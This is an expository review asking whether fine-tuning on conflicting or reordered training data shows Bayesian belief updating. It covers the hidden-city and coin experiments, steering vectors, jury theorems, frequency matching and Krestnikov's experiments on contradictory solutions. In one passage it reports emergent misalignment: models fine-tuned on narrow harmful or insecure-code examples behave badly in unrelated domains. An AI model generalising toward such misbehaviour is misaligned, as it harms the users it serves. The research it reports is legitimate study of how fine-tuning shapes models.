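# Conflicting and reordered training evidence as tests of belief-like updating in fine-tuning

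## Hidden variables in fine-tuning data and the Bayesian reading

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training on examples sets its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. Sometimes a trained model can output a fact that none of the examples contained, because the examples together implied it. Some researchers describe this as Bayesian updating, after the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in light of evidence. In their account, the model starts with probabilities for the possible facts, and the examples shift them.

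The experiments behind that description do little to test it, because their evidence mostly supported the same conclusion. Training on conflicting evidence, or on the same evidence in a different order, is a better test. Here, "evidence" means training data. Evidence in a prompt doesn't change the weights and is a separate subject, although some useful theory comes from studying it.

### What a gradient step does

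Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pre-training). Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Both rest on the same operation. Take a training example with a prompt x and an answer y. The model, with weights θ, gives the answer some probability p(y | x), and the loss L is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a low loss means that the model already expected the answer. The gradient of the loss measures, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

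θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

This formula has no term for facts or hypotheses. A training step makes the answers in the batch more probable. It also changes the model's behaviour on other prompts, because every prompt runs through the same weights. The surprising results in this field all come from those changes on other prompts.

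### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A hidden variable is a quantity that no training example states but that explains many of them together. Suppose a dataset gives the distances from City 50337 to Santiago, Sydney and hundreds of other cities without identifying City 50337. The identity of City 50337 is then a hidden variable.

A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule starts with a prior, the probability of each candidate before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability that a given item would have if a given candidate were the right one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of every item, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior: the probabilities of the candidates after the reasoner has taken the evidence into account. For two candidates the arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If the items are independent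 once the city is fixed, then

log [P(Paris | D) / P(London | D)] = log [P(Paris) / P(London)] + Σᵢ log [P(dᵢ | Paris) / P(dᵢ | London)]

where D is the whole dataset and dᵢ is one item in it. Each item adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to a running total. A total of 0 means even odds, and one of about 2.2 (in natural logarithms) means 90 per cent for Paris. The amounts can be small. If a coin lands heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time, one head adds only 0.13 in favour of 80, while one tail subtracts 0.41.

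### The city experiment

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the City 50337 experiment in *Connecting the Dots* and named the ability it tests "inductive out-of-context reasoning", which means inferring a hidden variable from scattered training examples and using it later without any of those examples in the prompt. The word "inductive" distinguishes this from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on data that stated the fact outright (a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German) and tested whether the model would act on it.

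The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each identified by a random five-digit code. Each training example asked for the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. The researchers used 500 known cities for each code, all at least 2,000 km away, so that a model could not learn the location from a neighbouring town. They added random noise of up to ±200 km to each distance and rounded it to the nearest hundred, which ruled out an exact match with figures memorised in pre-training. Five phrasings of every question brought the total to 25,225 examples, 5,045 per city. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these for one epoch in batches of 32, or roughly 790 gradient steps, and repeated the procedure ten times with new codes, phrasings and data order.

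Every example included the same instruction, which described a GPS company that gives each city in the world a unique ID. So the model did not have to infer that each code stood for a single real city.

After fine-tuning, the researchers asked which city the code stood for, what country it was in and what people commonly ate there, none of which had been asked in training. Some questions were open, and others offered five choices, with wrong answers close to the right one. For Paris, the alternatives might be Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin and London, or Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice. The baseline for multiple choice was the model without fine-tuning. That model mostly refused the open questions, which would have made it too easy to beat, so the baseline for those was how often the fine-tuned model gave a code's correct answer when asked about any of the codes. A model that answered "Paris"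 to everything would not beat this baseline.

For known cities that it had not seen in training, the fine-tuned model's distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time when asked an open-ended question. On the food question, it assigned 57 per cent probability to the right dish when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did better. GPT-3.5 did no better than baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

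Four other tasks used the same design.

| Task | Hidden variable | One training example | A later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | How often a named coin lands heads | The result of one flip | Is the coin's bias 0.7 or 0.8? |
| Functions | The arithmetic behind a nonsense name | One input with its output | Write out the function |
| Mixture of functions | A pair of functions with no name attached | Three inputs and outputs from one of the pair | Which functions were in use? |
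| Parity learning | Variables that are each 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of several is odd or even | What is the value of this one? |

Performance was uneven. In the functions task, the models could often write out x − 1 but showed no sign of being able to write out x + 5, and Treutlein and colleagues could only guess why. The coins task is the most informative of the four here because its training examples conflict, with the same coin landing heads in some and tails in others. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80 per cent of the time came to give heads a probability of over 90 per cent, whereas a posterior over the coin's bias would have settled near 80 per cent. The models saw every flip four times, but this does not explain the gap, because counting each flip four times would make a reasoner too sure of the 80 per cent estimate without changing it. The researchers suspected either a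 side effect of the models' earlier training on human preferences or some undisclosed step in OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Later experiments studied hidden facts about the model's own behavior rather than about the world. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several by Betley and colleagues. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models could report that the code they write is insecure. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain made models behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to answer other questions as though it lived in that century.

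Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closest to measuring a prior and a posterior directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then put sample replies in the prompt and asked the model for its name. German replies made it more likely to answer "Pangolin", the name of the German-speaking bot, than it was without samples. Replies made up mostly of words beginning with vowels, the habit of a bot called Axolotl, made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". By Bayes' rule, replies that fit Axolotl better than the other bots should have raised its probability. However, this evidence was in the prompt rather than the fine-tuning data.

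### The Bayesian reading as a claim

The clearest statement of the Bayesian reading comes from three researchers at Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. Their subject is the character that an AI assistant plays, and the argument carries over to a hidden city with little change. It has these premises:

1. Pre-training leaves the model with something like a distribution over the possible values of the hidden variable. This is the prior.
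2. Each training example acts as evidence. Training on it shifts weight towards the values that predicted the example and away from the values that predicted something else.
3. The result is a posterior, and the model's later answers draw on it, including answers to questions that look nothing like the training data.

Marks and colleagues say only that training "can be viewed as" updating a distribution, and they are unsure how complete an account this gives. This is a claim about the outcome. It is true if the network's answers after training match those of a reasoner who started from some reasonable prior and weighed the examples properly, even if the network doesn't compute them that way. A stronger claim, about the mechanism, is that the network somewhere represents the candidates with their probabilities and that gradient steps adjust those probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule would.

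Even the outcome claim fits the city results only loosely. After 5,045 consistent examples, the posterior probability of Paris should be close to 1, but the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time. That figure averages over ten runs and five cities, so it may combine runs where the model learned the city with runs where it didn't. A direct question may also be a poor measure of what a model has learned.

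A failure from the same project is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian reading. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues attributed this to a bias towards famous cities left over from pre-training, which resembles a prior. But the two cities are about 350 km apart and the noise was at most 200 km, so many of the distances would be impossible if the city were Istanbul. A few hundred of them should overwhelm any prior that gives Ankara a meaningful probability. Either the prior gave Ankara almost none, or fine-tuning did not update the model as much as the evidence warranted.

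### Memorised associations and constant vectors

The simplest alternative to the Bayesian reading is that fine-tuning stores associations. In the crudest version, the model memorises thousands of distances and infers the city from them when asked. The failure with examples in the prompt counts against this, because a model that cannot infer a city from 200 visible distances is unlikely to infer it from distances it must first recall. A looser version is still possible, in which the code name repeatedly appears with distances that fit Paris, so training links it to what the network has already learned about Paris. This would not involve weighing Paris against other candidate cities.

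*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes the second rival explanation concrete by proposing that fine-tuning on these tasks often amounts to learning a single steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a network's activations at some layer to push the output in a chosen direction. Activations are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network processes text.

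They worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model, and fine-tuned it by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes an original weight matrix W and trains only a correction to it, so that the layer turns an input x into

h = (W + (α/r) BA) x

where A and B are thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin, and α is a scaling constant. The correction can in principle add something different for every input. To see whether it did, the researchers put an adapter of rank 64 on a single layer and recorded what it added at 20 positions in a training example and at 20 positions in an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleets. In the three tasks that they compared (risky or safe choices, functions and locations), the 40 additions nearly all lay along one line. (The measure ignored sign, so an addition in the opposite direction counted as a match.)

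Wang and colleagues next extracted that common direction and added it to the untouched model as a constant vector. On a function task, this matched the adapter at early layers, but it was more erratic and generalised worse. They then trained vectors from scratch by gradient descent, without the adapter. For the function and city tasks, they added the vector only where the code name occurred. These trained vectors did as well as the adapters or better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the concept and that other parts of the network already use that representation for many purposes. Pushing the model towards the concept would therefore improve its answers to all sorts of questions at once.

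The evidence is weakest for the city task. Adapters on every layer, the more usual method, produced almost no out-of-context reasoning about cities or functions in Gemma. A single-layer adapter did well on functions, but for Tokyo, the only city with layer-by-layer results in the paper, its accuracy was modest at a few middle layers and lower elsewhere. Training also did not find a single direction for each concept, such as a "Tokyo direction". In the functions task, the learned vectors were not very similar to the obvious candidate, the activations for the real function minus those for its code name, and they varied noticeably between random starts.

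Support is stronger where the hidden variable is the model's own behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the analysis with other models and a rank-1 adapter on one layer. After training on insecure code, 85 per cent of the model's answers about itself described the habit correctly, compared with 82 per cent with a much larger adapter and 87 per cent with a single trained vector. In a game where the model tries to make its partner say "ring", the figures were 66, 72 and 66 per cent. The finding is that such a small change is enough for the model to describe its behaviour this accurately. The constant direction follows from the method, because a rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one direction.

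A constant vector is compatible with the Bayesian reading as a claim about outcomes. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied prompts and steering vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, without any fine-tuning. In their model, the examples in a prompt contribute the likelihood term of the log-odds, and a steering vector adds a constant, exactly as a different prior would. The model's predictions correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at 0.98. Following the neuroscientist David Marr's view that one can analyse the same system at several levels, they suggest that an addition to the activations and a shift in belief may describe the same event. To fit the data, however, they had to let evidence build up more slowly than the number of examples, whereas a strict Bayesian would count each independent example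 in full. The vector also casts doubt on the Bayesian reading as a claim about mechanism, because gradient descent can find a useful vector by lowering the loss without weighing the examples correctly.

### Why agreement cannot settle it

Let ℓᵢ be the log-likelihood ratio that item i contributes in favour of Paris, and suppose that some learning process gives each item a multiplier mᵢ of its own:

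final log-odds = starting log-odds + Σᵢ mᵢ ℓᵢ

For a Bayesian, every multiplier is 1. If all the evidence favours Paris, every ℓᵢ is positive, and almost any set of positive multipliers leads to the same answer once there are thousands of items. A process that gave each example a tenth of its proper weight would still end at Paris, and so would one that ignored the first half of the data. Stored associations and a trained vector would also lead to Paris. When all the evidence agrees, a model that moves the wrong way, as with Axolotl, can count against the Bayesian reading, but a model that moves the right way is also consistent with the rival explanations.

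Once some items favour London, the terms have different signs, and the balance depends on the multipliers, or how much each item counted. Given a prior and a likelihood, the Bayesian reading predicts that balance in advance. Changing the order of the items also tests the multipliers. For a variable that stays fixed, the Bayesian sum is the same in any order, while a gradient step depends on the model weights left by earlier steps. Treutlein and colleagues varied the order from run to run, but they also changed the code names and phrasings and averaged over the runs, so their error bars don't separate any effect of order from the effects of the other changes.

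Neither test is decisive unless its premises are chosen carefully. A reasoner who sees sixty items supporting Paris and forty supporting London may treat the forty as errors or conclude that the code stands for two places, and these interpretations lead to different posteriors. With enough freedom to choose the prior and the likelihood after seeing the data, a defender of the Bayesian reading could accommodate almost any result.

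## What a coherent posterior predicts from conflicting evidence

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains ten items about City 50337, of which seven fit Paris and three fit London. One reasoner who follows Bayes' rule might become almost certain that the code means Paris, while another might conclude that it means Paris about two thirds of the time. Both can be coherent because they make different assumptions about how the ten items arose. Anyone testing a fine-tuned model has to choose one of these assumptions before looking at the model's answers.

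### One true value and some errors

The single-value reading assumes that the hidden variable has one true value and that the contrary items are errors. Let each item be right with probability r, independently of the others and whichever city is the true one. With n_A items for Paris and n_B for London, the sum of log-likelihood ratios reduces to

log-odds after = log-odds before + (n_A − n_B) log(r / (1 − r))

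If r is 0.8, every Paris item multiplies the odds of Paris by 4 and every London item divides them by 4, so the change in the odds depends only on the difference between the two counts. From even odds, 7 Paris items and 3 London items give odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1. Doubling the dataset to 14 Paris items and 6 London items gives 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, although the split is still 70:30.

Condorcet derived a version of this formula for juries in the eighteenth century, and List (2004) extended it to allow for a prior in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. If all the jurors are equally reliable, the larger jury's verdict is more likely to be right because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12, even though it is natural to trust the unanimous verdict more.

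The prior can determine which answer a reasoner favours. A reasoner who starts at 1,000 to 1 against Paris is still at about 4 to 1 against it after seeing 7 items for Paris and 3 against, but reaches about 66 to 1 in favour after 14 for and 6 against. So a model that keeps the answer supported by fewer items is not necessarily incoherent.

Unequal error rates can have the same effect. Suppose 40 per cent of items would point to London if the city were Paris, but only 10 per cent would point to Paris if it were London. An item pointing to Paris multiplies the odds for Paris by 6, while one pointing to London divides them by only 2.25. Four Paris items and six London items together give odds of about 10 to 1 for Paris.

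Fine-tuning sets seldom come with a stated error rate, which weakens the rule that only the difference counts. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) argue that a vote also carries information about the voters. The closer the vote is to an even split, the harder the jurors probably found the case. They treat reliability as unknown, with every value between 0.5 and 1 equally probable at first, and update it together with the verdict. In their model, a vote of 10 to 0 is right with probability 0.9995, while a vote of 56 to 44, despite its larger margin, is right with probability 0.8839.

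For the city, this model gives odds of 7.8 to 1 for Paris from 7 items against 3, and 24.5 to 1 from 14 against 6, far below 256 to 1 and 65,536 to 1. But Romeijn and Atkinson also prove that if the majority's share stays fixed above one half, the probability that the majority is wrong falls to zero as the items accumulate. At 600 against 400, that probability is below one in a billion.

Fine-tuning sets often have thousands of items, so on the single-value reading the coherent response is usually majority following, which means giving nearly all the probability to the answer with the larger share. Very close splits are an exception. If the reliability were unknown, a 51:49 split of 5,045 items, the number per city in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, would give the majority answer a probability of about 92 per cent.

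### A source that produces both

The mixture reading assumes that the source produces both kinds of item in some stable proportion. A coin does this. So would a GPS company that had given one code to two offices and recorded distances from Paris for some fraction θ of its entries. The unknown quantity is now θ. If every value of θ is equally probable at the start, the probability that the next item favours Paris is

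(n_A + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the total number of items. The uniform prior has the same effect as one imaginary item on each side. For 7 against 3 the result is 0.667, and for 14 against 6 it is 0.682. More data at the same split would bring the probability closer to 0.7 but never to certainty. On this reading, weighing the evidence in proportion is the coherent response.

Doubling the evidence from 7 against 3 to 14 against 6 only raises the prediction for Paris from 0.667 to 0.682, but it makes the prediction more resistant to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a belief's current prediction its content, and measures its weight by how many new observations would count for as much. For an ideal reasoner, this weight is the number of items the belief is based on. Five more London items would lower the prediction based on 7 against 3 to 0.471,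 making London the favourite. The same five items would lower the prediction based on 14 against 6 to 0.556, so Paris would stay ahead.

In Romeijn and Atkinson's model, the choice of hypothesis and the unknown reliability combine into one number between 0 and 1, the chance that an item favours Paris. Every value is equally probable at first, as in the mixture calculation. Any given dataset therefore has the same probability on both readings, and after 7 items for Paris and 3 against, the probability that the next item favours Paris is 0.667 on both. On the single-value reading, the city is Paris with a probability of 89 per cent, while on the mixture reading there is no single city to name.

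With these priors, the reasoner cannot learn which reading is right from any number of items. It needs another source of information, such as an instruction in the training examples. The city experiment's instruction mentions unique IDs, so the single-value reading fits there, while the mixture reading fits coin flips.

### Evidence assumed to be error-free

Both formulas allow for some items being wrong. If a reasoner is certain that every item is right, one Paris item rules out London and one London item rules out Paris. A dataset containing both then has probability zero under every hypothesis, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined.

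This could easily happen with the city data. The noise never exceeded 200 km, so a reasoner who treated that limit as absolute would conclude that no single city could produce a mixture of distances from Paris and distances from Tokyo. The reasoner can avoid this by starting with a small probability on another explanation, such as a faulty data generator or a code with two meanings. When the contradictions appear, that explanation gains almost all the probability.

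Near-certainty causes a milder form of the same problem. At r = 0.999, 7 items against 3 give odds of about a trillion to 1, even though three or more errors in ten items should happen only about once in eight million datasets. Someone who saw such a dataset would have more reason to doubt that r is 0.999 than to accept those odds.

### Variables that allow a compromise

When conflicting evidence is about a location, the true value can lie between the two reported ones. Suppose seven readings put an object at position 0 on a line and three put it at position 10, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior centres on the average, 3, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The reasoner is then confident that the object is near 3, although every reading is at least three noise standard deviations from that position.

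This answer is coherent if the noise is assumed to be Gaussian, because an error of 10 is then so improbable that ten medium-sized errors are more probable than three huge ones. *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) calls such a result an "undesirable compromise", since no source of information supports it. The usual remedy is a noise distribution with heavier tails, which makes large errors more probable. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012), O'Hagan and Pericchi's review of fifty years of work on the problem, reports that such models typically favour one source and wholly or partly reject the other as the conflict grows.

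Suppose that 5 per cent of the readings in the example are outliers that could fall anywhere along a stretch of 100 units. Position 0 is then about 20 trillion times as probable as position 3 and about 330 billion times as probable as position 10. The second figure is roughly 759 to the fourth power, and the exponent is still 7 minus 3, so allowing for outliers makes the posterior follow the majority again.

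A strange answer from a fine-tuned model may therefore be coherent. If training used equal numbers of distances from Paris and Madrid, naming Bordeaux, which is about halfway between them, would be reasonable under Gaussian noise but not if the instructions had warned that some entries were simply wrong.

### Repeated items

Developers often train on the same dataset for several epochs. If a reasoner counted 7 against 3 three times, as though there were 30 separate items, the odds at r = 0.8 would rise from 256 to 1 to about 16.8 million to 1. None of this increase is justified, because once the first copy is known, the second is certain whichever city is correct, so its log-likelihood ratio is 0. The jury results require independent votes for the same reason, and Romeijn and Atkinson mention that unanimity in a small jury may result from groupthink. Paraphrases in fine-tuning data pose a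 similar problem, since five phrasings of one measurement should count as one measurement.

On the mixture reading, the effect of overcounting is harder to see. Counting every item three times moves the prediction only from 0.667 to 0.688, but it raises the evidence weight from 10 items to 30. Five new London items would then lower the prediction to 0.595 instead of the correct 0.471. Overcounting can thus leave a model's current answer looking correct while making the model too slow to revise it.

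### Why training matches frequencies

Gradient descent minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average over the training examples of the loss −log p(y | x). Suppose the same prompt appears n times, with answer A in n_A cases and B in n_B. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss is

L(p) = −(n_A/n) log p − (n_B/n) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −n_A/(np) + n_B/(n(1 − p)), which is zero when p = n_A/n. The loss is lowest at that point, so for a 70:30 split the best probability to give answer A is 0.7. Giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data is called frequency matching. It minimizes the loss for any number of possible answers because, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, the cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

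Fine-tuning differs from Bayesian updating in how much each item changes the log-odds. In the simplest case, training adjusts only one number, the log-odds of A. A step on an A item raises it by η(1 − p), and a step on a B item lowers it by ηp, where η is the learning rate and p is the model's probability of A. As p rises, A items have less effect and B items have more. At p = 0.7, seven increases of 0.3η balance three decreases of 0.7η. In Bayesian updating, each item changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the value of p, so the odds of A keep growing under the same seven-to-three mix.

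Average loss is lowest when the model gives Paris a probability of 0.7, whatever the model "believes". If part of the network encoded odds of 256 to 1 for Paris, and the model answered the training prompt with the corresponding probability of 0.996, its average loss would be 1.67, compared with 0.61 for an answer of 0.7. Training would push those answers towards 0.7 and might leave the encoded odds unchanged. A lookup table of answer frequencies, with no representation of a city, would reach the same minimum. A 70 per cent answer in the training format therefore neither shows that the model has adopted the mixture reading nor rules out a confident single-value posterior elsewhere in the network.

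Repeating the whole dataset does not move the minimum, because the shares stay the same. Tripling only the Paris items moves it to 21 out of 24, or 0.875.

The derivation applies to each prompt separately, so if every question occurs only once, a large enough network can memorise all the answers, and the derivation doesn't determine how it will answer a new question. The prediction may also fail because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum and the model's earlier training still affects its answers. The coin models of Treutlein and colleagues overshot the true share of heads rather than matching it.

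### How greedy decoding looks like majority following

A language model outputs probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next piece of text. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60 per cent and "London" 40 per cent, greedy decoding will produce "Paris" in all of a hundred trials, while sampling from the same probabilities will produce "Paris" about 60 times and "London" about 40.

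Many systems have a temperature setting T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. With the same model weights, a 60:40 split stays 60:40 at T = 1, becomes 69:31 at T = 0.5, and becomes 88:12 at T = 0.2. Temperatures between 0 and 1 therefore distort the split less than always choosing the most probable answer does.

Researchers have seen this kind of exaggeration in several systems. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), which studied image-labelling models that choose the highest-scoring labels, men made up 40 per cent of the people shown serving in the training images but only 12 per cent in the predictions. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), beam search, which looks for the most probable whole output, amplified dataset biases in generated text more than a method that roughly samples from the model's probabilities. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question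 Answering* (2026) recommends greedy decoding for questions with a fixed set of answers but warns that it can amplify biases from the training data.

Decoding may not be the only cause. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) argues from a theoretical analysis of recommendation systems that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can themselves magnify small differences in frequency. To separate this from the effect of decoding, a researcher has to read the model's probabilities directly or draw many samples at a temperature of 1.

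### Questions and measurements that can reveal a posterior

The table gives the coherent predictions for three small datasets, starting from even odds, and the probability that minimises the training loss.

| Items for Paris and London | Odds that the city is Paris, r = 0.8 | Odds that the city is Paris, r unknown | Next item favours Paris, mixture reading | Lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
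| 7 and 3 | 256 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| 10 and 6 | 256 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 | 0.611 | 0.625 |
| 14 and 6 | 65,536 to 1 | 24.5 to 1 | 0.682 | 0.700 |

The last two columns are close even here, and with thousands of items would be practically identical. Questions in the training format therefore can't distinguish a coherent reasoner on the mixture reading from a table of frequencies. Questions about the city itself, such as which country it is in, are more useful, provided training never rewarded an answer to them. On the single-value reading, the answers should depend on the difference between the counts as well as their ratio.

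Large datasets also make the difference hard to detect, because the odds become so extreme that every version of the single-value reading predicts near-certainty. A test therefore needs items that are few or individually weak. At r = 0.51, for example, a margin of 100 items gives odds of only about 55 to 1.

The measurement has to cover every form that an answer can take. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows why, using models trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If the errors take ten different forms, a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct solution 50 per cent and each error 5 per cent. The correct solution then wins every one-to-one comparison, even though the errors together are just as likely. Averaging over training runs can also mislead, because seven runs that give Paris 100 per cent and three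 that give London 100 per cent have the same average as ten runs that each give Paris 70 per cent and London 30 per cent.

A coherent reasoner answers every question from the same posterior, so we can test for coherence by comparing answers to different kinds of question. Li and colleagues did this with evidence in prompts. They showed Llama-3.1-8B records of 64 coin flips and measured how far its answers followed the proportion of heads, where 1 means exactly and 0 means not at all. The model's prediction of the next flip scored 0.74, while its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses scored 0.02. Whether the model appears to have taken in the evidence therefore depends on which question it is asked.

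Even consistent answers don't show how a model produced them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner on a flight recommendation task. Its behaviour was close to Bayesian, but the researchers also had to examine its middle layers and exchange beliefs between models to find out whether it held and used beliefs.

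Evidence weight offers a way to test the mixture reading without looking inside the network. Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning two models to the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, then giving both the same contrary evidence. They have not run this comparison. In their prompting experiments, they matched each model's estimate after a record of 64 flips to its estimate after a summary of the counts, then added the same 16 new flips in both cases. An ideal reasoner would have revised both estimates equally. In five of the six models tested this way, one estimate moved between 1.6 and 2.5 times as far as the other.

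## Proportion, majority or consistency in training on contradictory answers

Few experiments have trained a model on contradictory answers in known proportions and then measured the probability it assigns to each. Krestnikov ran the most careful one, training models from random weights on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The models therefore had no earlier knowledge of mathematics that could counteract the errors.

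### Two solutions to every problem

A program generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions in English. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears with one correct solution and one incorrect one. In a second corpus, each problem has only one solution, which is correct half the time. The main models use the GPT-2 architecture, have 3.5, 12, 26 or 86 million parameters, and process text one character at a time.

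Some of the corpora contain random errors, where the program inserts one plausible slip at a random step. A problem whose correct answer is 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11. Other corpora contain coherent errors, where the same false rule applies to every problem of a type. If the rule expands a(b + c) to ab + c, then 3(2x + 5) always becomes 6x + 5.

The hidden variable in this experiment is the system of rules behind the solutions. Coherent errors are evidence for an alternative system, just as distances that contradict the rest but all fit London are evidence for London. Random errors are more like contradictory distances that each fit a different city.

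Krestnikov measures the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σⱼ P(errorⱼ))

The sum includes every incorrect solution the program could have produced for that problem. Half the training solutions are correct, so a model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent, regardless of how many different errors there are.

### Random errors against one false rule

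At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0 per cent when the errors were random and 48.8 per cent when they followed one false rule. The model therefore gave random errors a somewhat smaller share than frequency matching predicts, and gave the coherent error about the predicted share. The table shows the results for random errors at every size. Its last column gives the more common measure, how often the model assigns the correct solution a higher probability than one sampled error.

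| Parameters | Share, two solutions per problem | Share, one solution per problem | Comparisons won by the correct solution, two solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 72% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 84% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 89% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 87% |

A model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many answers, including the incorrect ones on the list, so the low shares in the first column aren't evidence that small models are biased towards errors. On a related corpus with no errors, where the ideal score is 100 per cent, the smallest model scored 64.1 per cent and the largest 99.7.

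It is less clear why the larger models score above 50. A model that can't predict which error is coming still minimises its loss by giving the errors half the probability in total. Either training stopped short of that minimum, or the measure missed some of the errors' probability. The share counts only errors the program could have made, but a model might also give some probability to similar errors that the program never makes. If it gave 50 per cent to the correct solution, 35 per cent to errors the program could have made and 15 per cent to other errors, its share would be 59 per cent even though it had no preference for correct answers. Krestnikov acknowledges that a good score on an error-free corpus doesn't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

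For coherent errors, the correct solution's share stayed near 50 per cent in almost every version of the experiment. It was 50.1 per cent at 86 million parameters on the corpus with one solution per problem, and 49.7 per cent at 418 million parameters with the newer Qwen3 design. The one exception was a single false rule built in a different way, for which the share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and higher in smaller models. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule explain the difference.

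Another test with the largest GPT-2-style model gave each problem one correct solution and one, two or four incorrect ones with random errors. Frequency matching predicts shares of 50, 33.3 and 20 per cent for the correct solution, but the actual shares were 56.3, 44.9 and 36.1 per cent. (The first is lower than 59.0 because this test used a looser selection of problems.) The excess over frequency matching grew from 6.3 to 16.1 points, or from 7.3 to 11.4 on problems where the correct and incorrect solutions have the same length. Krestnikov had only two training runs per condition and concludes only that the preference doesn't shrink as errors are added, not that it grows. If the model had treated all the errors as one answer and followed the majority, the correct solution's share would have fallen towards zero.

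### How splitting the errors inflates accuracy

In the table, the correct solution at 3.5 million parameters holds less than a fifth of the probability but wins 72 per cent of its comparisons. This can happen because each comparison is with only one error. If the correct solution has 30 per cent of the probability and each of seven errors has 10 per cent, the correct solution wins all seven comparisons, although the errors together have 70 per cent.

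Splitting the errors into more forms therefore raises the correct solution's win rate even if its probability stays the same or falls. This undermined much of the first version of the preprint *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, which proposed that training favours whatever compresses best. Correct solutions follow one short set of rules, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so the preference for the truth should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. An experiment in which the program chose at random among several false rules seemed to confirm this. The correct solution won 46.6 per cent of comparisons with one false rule, 77.6 per cent with two and 88.3 per cent with ten.

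The share of probability didn't follow the same pattern. It was 47.9 per cent with one rule, 47.8 with two and 38.7 with ten. Another experiment used a single false rule containing 1, 4, 16 or 64 separate constants. At 86 million parameters, as the number of constants increased, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent, while its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6 to 51.3.

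In the latest version, Krestnikov withdraws the claim that the preference for correct solutions grows with the complexity of the false system. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable, so Krestnikov also withdraws the claim that coherent errors push the correct solution below chance. A third claim, that the preference for correct solutions exists at every model size, also failed.

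The same problem affects experiments on natural text. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs with altered names. When the same substitution was used throughout, the true paragraph won between 45.9 and 48.7 per cent of comparisons, close to the 50 per cent that frequency matching predicts. Under random substitution it won about 70 per cent, but frequency matching predicts that it would win nearly all of them, so this result doesn't show whether the models prefer the truth.

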